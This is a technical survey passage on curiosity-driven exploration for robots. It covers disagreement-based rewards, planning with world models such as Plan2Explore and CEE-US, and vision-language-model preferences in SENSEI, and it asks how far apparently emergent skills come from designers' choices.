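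## Planning towards outcomes the robot cannot yet predict

The four-legged robot in the last experiment rarely walked to the box, so its program had almost nothing to reward. Most of the rewards described so far have this limitation, because the program computes them only after the robot has moved and sensed the result. A robot with a world model can simulate movements first, then carry out the one whose predicted result is most uncertain.

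### Why looking ahead saves trials

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, call the usual approach retrospective. A robot encounters an event that its world model failed to predict, receives a reward for the error, and learns to repeat what it did. By then, the model can predict the event. The reward that Zarifis and colleagues gave their camera-guided arm is also retrospective, because it depends on an error the world model has already made.

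Looking ahead matters most when real trials are slow. CEE-US, a method described below, controls a simulated arm at 25 steps per second. Before each step, it predicts the results of about 384 command sequences, each lasting 1.2 seconds. A physical arm would need nearly eight minutes to try them all, plus the time to put everything back after each attempt.

To plan towards outcomes it cannot yet predict, a robot needs a reward that its program can compute without the real result. The program can't compute prediction error until the sensor reading arrives, but it can train another network to estimate how large the error will be.

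### Disagreement between predictors

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, trained several world models on the same robot's experience and rewarded the robot for actions whose results they predicted differently. They wanted a reward that would not get stuck on randomness, and also used it on a physical robot, which learned to interact with objects from scratch. With $K$ predictors $f_1, \dots, f_K$, whose average forecast is $\bar f$, the reward is the variance of the forecasts:

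$$r_t = \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \big(f_k(o_t, a_t) - \bar f\,\big)^2$$

The formula does not include the next observation, $o_{t+1}$, so the program can compute the reward for an action before the robot takes it. With many sensor channels, the program sums or averages their variances.

The predictors usually have the same structure but start with different random weights and train on the data in different orders, or on different samples of it. They make similar forecasts where there is plenty of data, because training overrides the starting weights, but differ where data are scarce, because the starting weights still influence the forecasts.

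Here is an example with three predictors and made-up forecasts. The broken microphone now reads 0 or 1 at random, with equal probability.

| Situation | Three forecasts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow angle, after much practice | 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 | 0.0001 |
| Touch, for a push the robot has hardly tried | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.09 |
| Microphone, after 10 readings | 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.0225 |
| Microphone, after 1,000 readings | 0.485, 0.500, 0.515 | 0.0002 |

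A predictor that minimises squared error learns to predict the microphone's average, 0.5, which is the best forecast. If each predictor trains on its own $n$ readings, their expected disagreement is $0.25/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, even though the best forecast's squared error stays at 0.25. Sekar and colleagues show that disagreement approximates the information gain a robot can expect from an action.

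The protection is weaker when noise also enters the predictors' input. This probably explains why the disagreement reward lost coverage in the noisy version of Hou and colleagues' valley experiment, where each set of random numbers was new to every predictor.

### When the predictors are wrong together

Predictors can also agree on a wrong answer. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this in a simulation where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. Three predictors shared one fixed, pretrained image encoder. They changed the simulated world partway through each of 200 runs and compared each run with an identical one without the change.

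When the floor became slippery, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual level. A sudden shove to the block multiplied the error by 11.2 and left disagreement unchanged. The largest rise in disagreement, 13%, came from a change in the lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved.

The predictors received three successive images, so they could have used the block's motion to detect the slippery floor. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of motion, and the prediction error on that floor changed by less than 3%. During training, the floor's properties never varied and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next image. Using motion would have improved the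 predictions in training very little. More varied starting weights would not fix this, because none of the predictors uses the evidence that the floor has changed.

The experiment tested disagreement as a warning signal, and the predictors did not train on the new, slippery floor. Still, a robot rewarded for disagreement would have received less reward there, where its model was worst. The effect may differ in size on other systems, because the team used one task and trained the predictors only briefly.

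Disagreement also becomes less reliable further into an imagined future. In Khan and Šiljak's tests, its correlation with the real error fell from 0.56 at one step ahead to 0.22 at fifteen. *Biased Dreams* (2026) reports a related failure in recurrent world models, which carry a memory from step to step. Over long imagined sequences, disagreement no longer reflected the accumulated error, and the models overestimated the reward. A robot may therefore plan to reach an uncertain situation that could never occur.

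### From camera images to an exploring policy

Sekar and colleagues' method, Plan2Explore, uses a recurrent world model to explore from camera images alone. It builds on Dreamer, a program that trains policies on imagined experience. One round goes like this:

1. **Compress the images.** An encoder turns each colour image of 64 by 64 pixels (12,288 numbers) into 1,024 features.
2. **Summarise the situation.** The world model combines the features with its memory of earlier images and actions into a compact description, called a latent state. It also learns to predict the next latent state before the next image arrives.
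3. **Measure disagreement.** Five small networks each predict the next image's features from the latent state and an action. The variance of their predictions is the reward.
4. **Imagine.** Starting from stored situations, the exploring policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the five networks supply the reward. This repeats for several steps without generating any images.
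5. **Improve the policy.** A value network estimates the total disagreement still to come, and the program adjusts the policy to increase it.
6. **Act.** The policy controls the real or simulated robot, the program stores the new images, and all the networks train on them.

When researchers later specify a task, the program labels the stored images with the task's reward and trains a new policy in imagination. If the robot collects no further experience before the test, they call the result zero-shot.

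Sekar and colleagues used 20 simulated control tasks, each scored out of 1,000. The table gives zero-shot scores after 3.5 million steps of exploration. "Prediction error" is a version of the curiosity reward adapted to the same world model, and the last column shows scores for Dreamer, which received the task reward throughout.

| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer with task reward |
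|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", running | 784 | 496 | 1 | 889 |
| One-legged hopper, hopping | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

These were the best zero-shot results from images at the time, but Plan2Explore beat prediction error on only 12 of the 20 tasks. It was barely better than random actions at making the four-legged robot walk, and that robot had the most joints in the set.

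Plan2Explore's world model was more general than one trained for a single task. Dreamer trained its model while learning to make the cheetah run forwards, but that model was little better than random exploration for learning three new tasks, which involved running backwards or flipping. Plan2Explore did better on all three.

Looking ahead seems to have mattered more than the choice of reward. An agent that also used disagreement as its reward, but could plan only one step beyond its stored experience, averaged 227 across eight tasks, compared with 637 for Plan2Explore and 218 for random actions. The prediction-error agent, which could look further ahead because a network predicted its reward, averaged 442.

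Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, gave 24 intrinsic rewards the same advantage by training every exploring policy in Dreamer's imagination. Across nine settings, disagreement brought an average gain of 19.8%, about the same as random network distillation (20.1%) and slightly more than plain prediction error (17.7%). Two rewards that were based on several predictors and more elaborate than disagreement brought gains of 18.0% and 10.7%.

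Never Give Up, which multiplies novelty within an episode by novelty over the agent's lifetime, gained 23.8%. It did especially well in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. An agent that had explored with this reward scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while one that started from scratch scored 5.9. The best reward depended on the environment and on whether the agent received images or joint readings, so disagreement is now one good option among several.

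### A model made of objects and relations

Changing the world model can redirect exploration even if the reward stays the same. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, built their method, CEE-US, around a list of objects. For each block, the program receives 12 numbers that describe its position, orientation and motion. Five graph neural networks then predict what happens to each object from its relations to the others:

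$$\hat s^{\,i}_{t+1} = s^{\,i}_t + g_{\text{node}}\Big(s^{\,i}_t,\; c_t,\; \operatorname*{mean}_{j \neq i}\, g_{\text{edge}}(s^{\,i}_t, s^{\,j}_t, c_t)\Big)$$

Here $s^i_t$ is the state of object $i$, and $c_t$ contains the robot's own state and its command. The function $g_{\text{edge}}$ describes how object $j$ affects object $i$, and $g_{\text{node}}$ combines these effects into a predicted change. Both functions are small networks reused for every object and pair.

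Four blocks on a table divided into 100 squares can be arranged in 100 million ways, and an ordinary network has to learn from experience that a push works the same way wherever the other blocks are. A network that models the blocks in pairs has only 10,000 arrangements to learn for each pair, and a push to one block improves its predictions for all four. The predictors soon agree about movements through empty air, so most of the remaining disagreement is about contact with objects.

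Sancaktar and colleagues checked this with a simulated ball-shaped robot that could push four objects around a walled area. With graph networks, the predictors' disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of training. Ordinary networks took more than 100 rounds to reach this point, and their predictors also disagreed strongly about the walls.

They then used a simulated arm with four blocks. The arm began to move single blocks regularly after about 11 minutes of simulated play, picked them up after 40 minutes, and often threw and flipped them after a little over an hour. Three methods that learned an exploration policy without planning ahead (ICM, random network distillation and one-step disagreement) rarely touched a block in almost seven hours.

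When random network distillation replaced disagreement, with the planner and graph networks unchanged, the arm held blocks in the air more often but was later worse at flipping and throwing them. Random network distillation gives a novelty bonus for carrying a block to a new point in the air, even if the world model already predicts the result.

After the play phase, the team gave the planner reward functions for tasks the arm had never practised and did not train the model further. The percentages in the first four rows are shares of blocks, but stacking counts as a success only if the whole tower stands.

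| Task | Blocks | Graph networks | Ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move each block to its own target | 4 | 97% | 83% |
| Move each block to its own target | 6 | 96% | – |
| Flip | 4 | 88% | 25% |
| Throw onto a target out of reach | 4 | 61% | 32% |
| Stack | 2 | 91% | – |
| Stack | 3 | 27% | – |
| Stack | 4 | 2% | 0% |

The ordinary networks have a fixed number of inputs, so they could attempt only the versions with four blocks. The graph networks worked with six blocks after the robot had played with four, because they apply the same two functions to any number of blocks.

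The tests were new to the arm, but its designers had told the program which numbers belonged to which object, and the reward for stacking included a small bonus for moving the gripper towards the next block. Each command to the seven-jointed arm had only four numbers, three for the gripper's movement and one for its opening. The results are therefore evidence about exploring many objects, but little evidence about exploring with many actuators. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) describes newer systems, such as Dyn-O, that learn object-based models directly from pixels, which could remove the need for a ready-made list of objects.

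### Rewarding order

The reward may partly explain why the arm was bad at stacking. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (Sancaktar, Piater and Martius, 2023) points out that uncertainty rewards favour chaos when the world model is imperfect. A tiny change in a throw can change where the block lands, so the predictors' forecasts for throws keep differing. A stable tower is much easier to predict, so it soon earns no reward.

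They therefore added a reward for regular arrangements. The program takes every pair of blocks and measures how far apart the two are from left to right and from front to back, rounded to a grid. If $p(x)$ is the share of pairs with the offset $x$, the reward is

$$r^{\text{reg}} = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

which is the entropy of the offsets with its sign reversed. Three scattered blocks form three pairs with three different offsets, and the reward is −1.58. In an evenly spaced row, two of the pairs have the same offset, which raises the reward to −0.92. In a tower, all three offsets are zero and the reward reaches its maximum of 0.

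Regularity alone is a poor reward for exploration. The arm sometimes laid out a row and then left the blocks alone for the rest of the episode, because touching them would have lowered its reward. The team therefore added a disagreement reward with a weight of 0.1 and compared the combination with each reward on its own. This comparison used six blocks, so the results for disagreement differ from those in the previous table.

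| New task | Both rewards | Regularity only | Disagreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of 3 blocks | 75% | 64% | 40% |
| Pyramid of 5 blocks | 49% | 25% | 14% |
| Move 6 blocks to their targets | 90% | 74% | 90% |
| Throw 4 blocks | 32% | 21% | 49% |
| Flip 4 blocks | 63% | 65% | 73% |

The arm became much better at building and worse at throwing. The differences in flipping were within the variation between runs. With an exact simulator in place of the learned model, the planner built 99% of the towers and completed 97% of the throws, so the main limit was the model learned during play.

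The preference for towers came from the designers, who left height out of the formula. If they had included it, a row on the table would have scored as high as a tower.

### Asking a vision-language model what is interesting

Regularity is only one kind of thing that people find worth trying. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, took a broader judgement from GPT-4, a model trained on text and images that people had produced. SENSEI works as follows:

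1. Plan2Explore explores the environment and collects images.
2. GPT-4 receives pairs of these images with a short description of the environment, and picks the more interesting image in each pair, or neither.
3. A separate network learns to give higher scores to the images that GPT-4 preferred.
4. A new agent starts to explore. Its world model learns to predict the scores, so the program can judge imagined situations without consulting GPT-4 again.
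5. The exploring policy earns

$$r_t = r^{\text{sem}}_t + \beta\, r^{\text{dis}}_t,$$

where $r^{\text{sem}}$ is the predicted score and $r^{\text{dis}}$ the disagreement. The weight $\beta$ is small until the score passes a threshold, and then becomes larger. The agent therefore heads for something interesting first, and once there tries actions whose results it can't predict.

The team tested SENSEI on a simulated arm at a desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, buttons and blocks. In a million steps, Plan2Explore mostly stretched the arm out, while random network distillation moved it around the middle of the desk, where it often hit the buttons. SENSEI interacted with most of the objects more often than either method. SENSEI did about as well when GPT-4 wrote the description of the environment.

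Disagreement was still necessary as a reward alongside GPT-4's preferences. In a simple dungeon game, an agent had to fetch a key and open a chest. With GPT-4's preferences as its only reward, it often carried the key to the chest and stayed there, because standing beside the chest with the key already scored well and opening it would have ended the episode.

In another dungeon, an agent with SENSEI's world model learned the task in fewer than a few hundred thousand steps, while PPO needed more than 20 million, roughly a hundred times as many. The advantage falls to roughly tenfold or twentyfold if the agent's million steps of earlier exploration are included.

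GPT-4's judgements became less reliable when the arm hid an object, so the team gave it images from a second camera. GPT-4 can also compare only what the first round of exploration recorded, and the team found that SENSEI partly reinforced the behaviour from that round.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) drops the uncertainty reward. A vision-language model generates instructions based on the scene in front of a physical robot arm, such as pushing an object forward, and deliberately varies the wording. A pretrained policy then tries to follow each instruction. The arm played for up to eight hours without supervision, and the team used the recordings to train a world model that predicts video.

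Yin and colleagues chose this approach because it needs no reward design or extra training, and because varied intentions produce more meaningful behaviour than random changes to the commands. Six hours of this play gave better predictions than six hours of human demonstrations, with one measure of visual error 18% lower for missed grasps and 14% lower for collisions. The comparison did not include a robot rewarded for disagreement. The arm also started with a policy that could already grasp objects, so the method offers no way to begin on a new body.

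In *What You Think is What You See* (2026), the vision-language model is itself the agent. It writes a prediction of what it will see, acts, and receives a reward for the difference between its internal representation of that prediction and an encoding of the next image. The model is not prompted to judge what is interesting, but its training on human data affects which images differ from its predictions. The reward is again retrospective, since it depends on the next image.

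### Whether the reward is still intrinsic

GPT-4's score fails the tests for an intrinsic reward set by the 2026 research agenda and by Oudeyer and Kaplan. Its preferences come from human data rather than the agent's own lifetime, and they depend on what the sensors show, so an open drawer scores well because it is an open drawer. The disagreement term passes both tests, so SENSEI's total reward is only partly intrinsic.

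Sancaktar and colleagues defend the human contribution by arguing that a robot cannot know something is interesting before experiencing it. They compare GPT-4 to the caregivers who encourage a child's play. This fits the continuum that Barto, Singh and Lewis proposed, since evolution also gives animals preferences they did not learn.

Human preferences had already influenced the other methods, through the list of objects in CEE-US and the omission of height from the regularity formula. Those choices are visible in the code, but GPT-4's reasons for preferring an image are much harder to inspect. Its preferences may also be a poor guide for a body unlike any that people have used, such as a trunk-shaped arm with dozens of muscles, whereas disagreement can be computed for any body with a world model. SENSEI's tests could not have revealed this weakness because they counted interactions with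 drawers, buttons and keys, which people had put there to be used.

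## Skills that appear before any task succeeds

A robot with only an intrinsic reward sometimes learns what a person would call a skill, such as lifting a cube, although nobody rewarded it for lifting. Such results are hard to interpret because the skill may come from the reward, the robot's body, the objects around it, or decisions its designers made before the first trial.

### A curious arm and a curious humanoid

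Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, trained two simulated robots on prediction error alone. One was an arm with nine joints, three of them in its gripper, working in a bin with sloping walls and two cubes. The other was a humanoid with 20 joints on a flat floor. Each trained for 100,000 episodes, which for the arm adds up to 23 days of movement. The method, SelMo, works as follows:

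1. The robot acts, and the program stores the experience in one memory.
2. The world model draws old stretches of experience from this memory and scores every step by its current squared error $e_t$:

$$r_t = \tanh(10\, e_t)$$

3. The world model trains on the same stretches, and the program copies them, with their rewards, into another memory.
4. The policy trains on this other memory by off-policy learning. When the memory is full, the oldest entries leave first.

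$\tanh$ keeps the reward below 1. An error of 0.1 gives a reward of 0.76, and an error ten times as large gives only 1.00. The arm therefore gets little more reward for a violent swing than for a moderate surprise, which may help explain why it did not settle into extreme movements such as spinning.

| Episodes (approximate) | Arm | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Pushes both cubes around, then up the sloping walls, where they are easier to pick up | Learns to stay upright within 2,000 episodes, then stumbles forwards and backwards |
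| 15,000 | Prefers the red cube and lifts it for sustained periods | – |
| 25,000–30,000 | Lifts reliably without using the slopes | Swings its arms to take bigger steps |
| 40,000 | Carries cubes a long way, but at a lower height | Stands on one leg, catches itself when falling backwards, sits down |
| 55,000 | – | Walks again, with quick turns and backward leaps |
| 70,000 | Balances cubes on their edges and corners | Balances again, now with knee bends |
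| 80,000 | Starts to move both cubes at once | – |

Each column describes a single run. Groth and colleagues say that varied behaviour appeared consistently, but with one run per robot, readers can't tell whether a behaviour would appear in nearly every run or appeared by luck. The team also named most of the behaviours by watching videos. It scored the arm only on reaching and lifting each cube, and the humanoid only on walking forwards and backwards, so it has no measurements of balancing, sitting or leaping.

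### Why skills disappear

The arm kept lifting the cube from about episode 20,000 to episode 35,000. As the world model learned to predict the cube's motion, lifting began to bring less reward than other movements. Training the policy on those movements could then overwrite the lifting skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

SelMo trains its policy from a memory of 50,000 stretches of experience, which delays the change. The memory receives 64 new stretches at each update of the world model, and their rewards are not recalculated later, so the stored rewards come from roughly the last 780 versions of the model. The policy therefore learns from a mix of recent rewards, and once the last highly rewarded lifts have left the memory, training no longer favors lifting.

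A robot can also keep a skill that no longer shows up in its scores. After 40,000 episodes the arm still picked up cubes, but it carried them lower, which reduces its score on a lifting test. To distinguish a lost skill from an unused one, a team could start rewarding lifting directly and check whether the arm relearns it faster than an untrained arm learns it.

### Saving policies before they change

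Groth and colleagues saved a copy of the policy every 100 episodes. They then trained a new policy to lift the red cube, rewarding it only for success and letting it draw on five of the saved copies, which they kept fixed. For comparison, they trained another system without saved policies but with hand-designed auxiliary rewards for reaching and moving the red cube.

In tests with five random seeds, copies from episodes 10,000–20,000 or 20,000–30,000 helped about as much as the hand-designed rewards. Copies from the first 10,000 episodes helped less, so the benefit did not come simply from having five extra policies.

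This is better evidence than the timelines, but it covers one task on one robot. The arm was already lifting the red cube when the team saved many of the later copies, so the experiment shows that a robot can recover a skill but doesn't show that curious play prepares it for something new. The comparison also doesn't count the exploration itself, which took up to 30,000 episodes.

A run of 100,000 episodes produces 1,000 copies, and Groth and colleagues consider it an open question how to tell which are worth keeping. Skill codes, as in DIAYN, would keep several behaviours in one network. They also suggest saving old versions of the world model, since each would reward whatever was surprising when it was saved.

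### Attention to objects without a body

Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, found a simpler behaviour but measured it more thoroughly. Their simulated agent is a sphere with a camera in a room 10 metres square. It can move, turn, and apply forces directly to any object in view and within two metres.

The world model predicts the agent's actions from images, like the inverse model in ICM. A second network, the self-model, predicts the world model's error over the next few steps for any action the agent might take. At each step, the program samples 1,000 random actions and favours those with the highest predicted error. It can therefore evaluate an action before taking it, like the planning methods in the previous section.

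At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and the world model's error fell. The error rose again later because the agent had started interacting with objects, which made its actions harder to predict. The table gives the share of frames in which an object was in view and close enough.

| World model's problem | Choice of actions | Frames with an object |
|---|---|---|
| Guess the action | Random | 0.4% |
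| Guess the action | Curious | 61.1% |
| Guess the action, with an untrained image encoder | Curious | 47.9% |
| Predict the next compressed image | Curious | 12.8% |

Choosing actions that the agent expected to produce large errors in its world model made the largest difference. Learned vision mattered much less, since the agent with an untrained visual encoder still spent almost half its time with objects. The prediction problem mattered a great deal, although the agent sought out the world model's errors in both versions.

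*Emergence of Structured Behaviors from Curiosity-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, a shorter account of the work by Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), describes the agent in a room with two objects. The agent eventually gathered both and played with them together when its self-model predicted 40 steps ahead, but not when it predicted only 20.

Play also produced useful data. A simple classifier that used the networks' visual features identified which of 16 shapes was in view 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% when the agent had acted at random. Play with two objects raised the first figure to 39.7%.

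Some of the agent's attention to objects may be a form of the noisy-TV problem. If the agent presses an object into the floor, the object stays still whatever the force, so the world model cannot infer the action from the images. Even after training, the model identified the forces on objects correctly only 51% of the time. Haber and colleagues acknowledged this problem but had not solved it.

### Rewarding unpredictable futures

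Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, look further ahead than the next observation. Their method, C-TeC, rewards a robot for being in situations from which it is hard to tell where it will end up. It uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to distinguish pairs that belong together from pairs that don't:

1. The program takes a stored situation $s$ with its action $a$, and picks a later situation $s_f$ from the same episode. Sooner ones are more likely, with an average delay of about 100 steps at the usual setting.
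2. One encoder turns the situation and action into a point $\phi(s,a)$, and another turns the later situation into a point $\psi(s_f)$.
3. Training moves the two points closer together, and moves $\phi(s,a)$ away from later situations that belong to other stored steps.
4. The remaining distance is the reward:

$$r = \lVert \phi(s,a) - \psi(s_f) \rVert$$

A perfectly trained model would measure how much more likely $s_f$ is after this situation and action than in the stored experience as a whole. The average reward would then be

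$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(s_f \mid s,a)\,\big\Vert\,p(s_f)\big] = H[S_f \mid s,a] + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(s_f)\big].$$

Mohamed and colleagues call the first term on the right "surprise", because it is high when many futures are possible, and the second "familiarity", because it is high when those futures are common in memory. Suppose 40% of a robot's past experience took place in room A, 40% in room B, and 10% each in rooms C and D. In bits, four situations would earn:

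| Where the robot goes next | Surprise | Familiarity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any room, in proportion to past visits | 1.72 | −1.72 | 0 |
| A or B, equally likely | 1.00 | −1.32 | −0.32 |
| Always A | 0 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Always D | 0 | −3.32 | −3.32 |

In this idealised form, C-TeC rewards a robot for keeping many familiar options open. It gives the lowest reward for a reliable route to a rarely visited room, which is strange for an exploration method. In a small test on a branching path, the agent preferred to wait at a fork, which is consistent with keeping its options open. The formula is also nearly the opposite of empowerment, which rewards a strong connection between what a robot does now and what it senses later.

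Mohamed and colleagues note that a real model's errors add to the reward. These errors are probably largest in unfamiliar places, so they may be much of the reason the agent seeks novelty. The agent explored poorly when the team replaced the two encoders with a single network that scored each pair directly, which suggests that the learned distances matter as well as the formula. Pure noise adds little to the reward, because it does not help match a situation to its future. In a grid world with a noisy region, the agent still visited every cell.

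The team measured coverage by dividing space into cells and counting the cells reached. They tracked the torso of a four-legged "ant" and of a humanoid in mazes, and a cube that a robot arm could move between bins. The table compares C-TeC with an older exploration method based on a predictive model.

| Robot | C-TeC, 50 million steps | C-TeC, 500 million steps | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,916 | 2,500 | 849 |
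| Humanoid | 143 | 230 | 31 |
| Arm (cube positions) | 40,000 | 135,000 | 35,000 |

C-TeC also covered more cells than ICM, random network distillation and APT on all three robots, with five seeds each. The closest competitor was ETD, which rewards situations that take many steps to reach from anywhere the robot has been in the episode. The two methods were about equal on the ant, C-TeC was ahead on the humanoid with more variation between runs, and ETD was ahead on the arm.

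In a U-shaped maze, a humanoid trained with C-TeC learned to jump over the middle wall, which Mohamed and colleagues had not seen with any other exploration method. They show the jump in image sequences but give no count of how often it happened.

### What would count as emergence

*Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in curiosity-driven agents, an engineered signal still defines progress. To judge whether a skill is emergent, it is more useful to ask whether the designers' choices already contained it than whether it arose without any design, since none of these skills did.

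Lifting is emergent if the robot lifts less without the intrinsic reward, and if a team that had never thought of lifting could have chosen the same reward, observations, starting positions and stopping rules. If lifting depends on a choice that makes sense only to someone who wants objects lifted, it results from hidden task design. Researchers can't observe what another team would have chosen, but they can run ablations, which remove one choice at a time to see whether the robot still lifts.

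### The body and its surroundings

Some bodies move in an organised way without any reward, as the muscled robots did under DEP. If a skill also appears under DEP or random commands, curiosity isn't needed to explain it. But the body can't explain why the agent in Haber and colleagues' work attended to objects, because that agent had no limbs.

In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to reach goals in a U-shaped maze. With 64-layer networks, it collapsed on the ground while trying to get past the wall. With 256 layers, it learned to fold forwards and propel itself over the wall, or to sit on it and wriggle across.

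A different objective also got the humanoid over the wall, so the skill seems to depend a lot on having a wall that this body can cross. The objective matters too, because the other exploration rewards did not lead to a jump with the same body and wall. A deeper network is not always necessary, since the C-TeC humanoid's policy had only two hidden layers.

The sloping walls of the bin probably gave the arm similar help, because they made the cubes easier to pick up before it could lift them from the floor. Groth and colleagues suspect that the first lifts then kept the arm working with the red cube, because the world model could not yet predict how the cube's height would change. Repeating the run with vertical walls would show whether the arm needed the slopes to learn to lift.

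The timing of the agent's "developmental milestones" also depends partly on the size of the room. When Haber and colleagues halved the sides of the room and the agent's speed, the same stages appeared about four times as fast. The agent could still reach objects two metres away, so the share of the floor within its reach grew from about an eighth to half.

Burda and colleagues give a similar explanation for the high scores of some curious agents in video games. Game designers are good at arranging challenges in a helpful order, so an agent that looks for something new often makes progress. In *Breakout*, for example, hitting bricks creates more complicated patterns, while losing returns the agent to a familiar wall. In games where the score depended little on exploration, the curious agent could do worse than one acting at random.

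### The changing reward as a curriculum

The arm in Groth and colleagues' study first pushed cubes, then lifted them, then carried them. A robot has to touch a cube before it can lift it, so any method that eventually learns to lift will produce much the same order. The order therefore doesn't show that the changing reward acted as a curriculum, moving the arm on to a new skill whenever it had mastered one.

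In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that a simulated arm learned skills before it first completed a task, without a separate curiosity reward. They gave the arm a single finished state to reach in every episode, such as a lid on a box, and no reward for partial progress. Random actions never succeeded in 600,000 episodes on any of the three arm tasks. The trained arms first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with a block and 15,895 with a peg.

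Before these successes, the arms learned to move the gripper, then to nudge the object, then to pick it up. They also did unhelpful things, such as flipping the lid over. The arms learned the tasks with all five random seeds, which gives 95% confidence that more than 55% of such runs would succeed. Their methods differed. One arm flicked the block into the other bin, while another lifted it and put it down gently.

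*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) then showed that this method does contain a changing reward, although nobody designed it. The agent moves towards situations that its contrastive model represents as similar to the goal. At first, that includes almost every situation. Training makes the situations in failed attempts less similar to the goal, so the agent tries places it has not yet ruled out. Once it succeeds, the situations along the successful route become more similar to the goal, and it explores less.

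They tested this explanation by changing the model's representations. When they gave a patch of floor in a four-room maze the same representation as the goal, the agent went there far more often and detoured to it even on its way to the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite representation, the agent avoided it. The method also worked without neural networks on a small puzzle, but it needed about 100 times as much experience when they replaced the lists of numbers representing each situation with a table of single similarity scores.

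This is strong evidence that a changing reward can drive exploration, though it comes from mazes and a puzzle. No one has run such a test on the arm or the humanoid. A simple version would freeze the world model after 10,000 episodes. If the changing reward acts as a curriculum, the arm should stop moving on to new skills once it has learned to exploit the frozen model's errors.

### Choices that point towards a skill

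Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, object that most intrinsic rewards depend on variables that designers have chosen. The arm's observations are a good example. Of the 72 numbers in them, 24 describe the arm and 48 describe the cubes, with 24 for each cube. Eight of each cube's numbers give its type and size and never change. The other 16 give its position, its position relative to the gripper, and its orientation, speed and rotation.

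Picking up one cube can therefore change 16 numbers at once, and the world model may mispredict all of them. The arm was not rewarded specifically for touching cubes, but the observations made cubes a rich source of prediction error. With camera images instead, a small cube might have changed only a few pixels, and the same reward might have led the arm to wave in front of the lens.

Mohamed and colleagues ran a partial test of this kind on C-TeC. In one version, they specified which numbers mattered, such as the cube's position. In another, they used the complete observation, and C-TeC still covered more cells than ICM, random network distillation and APT, so its lead did not depend on specifying those numbers. However, the arm's complete observation had only 18 numbers, including the cube's position.

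In the work of Haber and colleagues, the designers influenced the agent through its self-model. With one object, the self-model predicted only whether the error would exceed a threshold, not the exact error. The team tuned this threshold "for object attention", so that nearly all errors during play were above it and nearly all errors from the agent's own movement were below it. Seeking errors above the threshold was therefore almost the same as seeking objects. Objects caused larger errors, so a curious agent might have found them without this tuning, but the 61% figure doesn't measure what untuned curiosity would do.

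Two design choices favour an upright posture in the humanoid. Every episode started with the robot standing, and ended early if its hips tilted more than 15 degrees. SelMo's reward is never negative, so ending an episode early can only reduce the robot's total reward, whatever it is curious about. If the robot earns an average of 0.3 per step, it collects 60 over a full episode of 200 steps, but only 6 if it falls after one second.

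Groth and colleagues recognise that this rule helped the humanoid learn to balance. The rule also prevented it from learning to crawl, roll or get up from the floor, although it could sit with a straight back.

In some games, an agent with no curiosity achieves a high score when it receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive. To control for this, Burda and colleagues removed the signal that a game had ended, so that dying was just another event. A humanoid rewarded for each step it stayed alive would probably learn to balance, but it would have no reason to sit down or leap. If it did neither, sitting and leaping would be better evidence for curiosity than balancing is.

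Agents do not always need such a rule to learn an upright posture. Shah and Tiomkin report that a humanoid-like agent learned to right itself and stay up with an intrinsic reward as its only signal. The reward measures how much information the agent produces in a controllable way. It probably favours an upright posture, without specifying one, because an upright body is unstable but controllable.

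### Telling the sources apart

The table lists ablations for the arm and the humanoid, with the closest test so far on any system.

| Possible source | Ablation | Result that would implicate it | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Move the same body with DEP or random commands | The skill still appears | Random actions never completed the tasks of Liu and colleagues |
| Surroundings | Give the bin vertical walls | Lifting comes later or not at all | The smaller room of Haber and colleagues |
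| Changing reward | Freeze the world model early | No further skills appear | The altered representations of Bastankhah and colleagues |
| Object numbers | Reward only errors about the arm's own joints | The arm ignores the cubes | The two versions of C-TeC |
| Stopping rule | Reward every upright step equally, without curiosity | The humanoid balances just as well | The games without an end signal in Burda and colleagues |
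| Upright start | Start lying down and let episodes continue after a fall | The humanoid never stands | The self-righting agent of Shah and Tiomkin |

A skill may depend on several sources at once. If lifting disappears when the walls are made vertical, and also when the world model is frozen, it depended on both the original wall shape and a world model that keeps learning. Each ablation also needs several seeds, or researchers could mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect.

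These experiments can test only skills that someone has thought to measure. Groth and colleagues note that scores defined in advance capture only a fraction of what their robots did. Counting visited cells doesn't require a list of skills, but it can miss some too. An arm that balances a cube on one corner hardly changes the cube's position, so the arm's most delicate skill would add almost nothing to the count.

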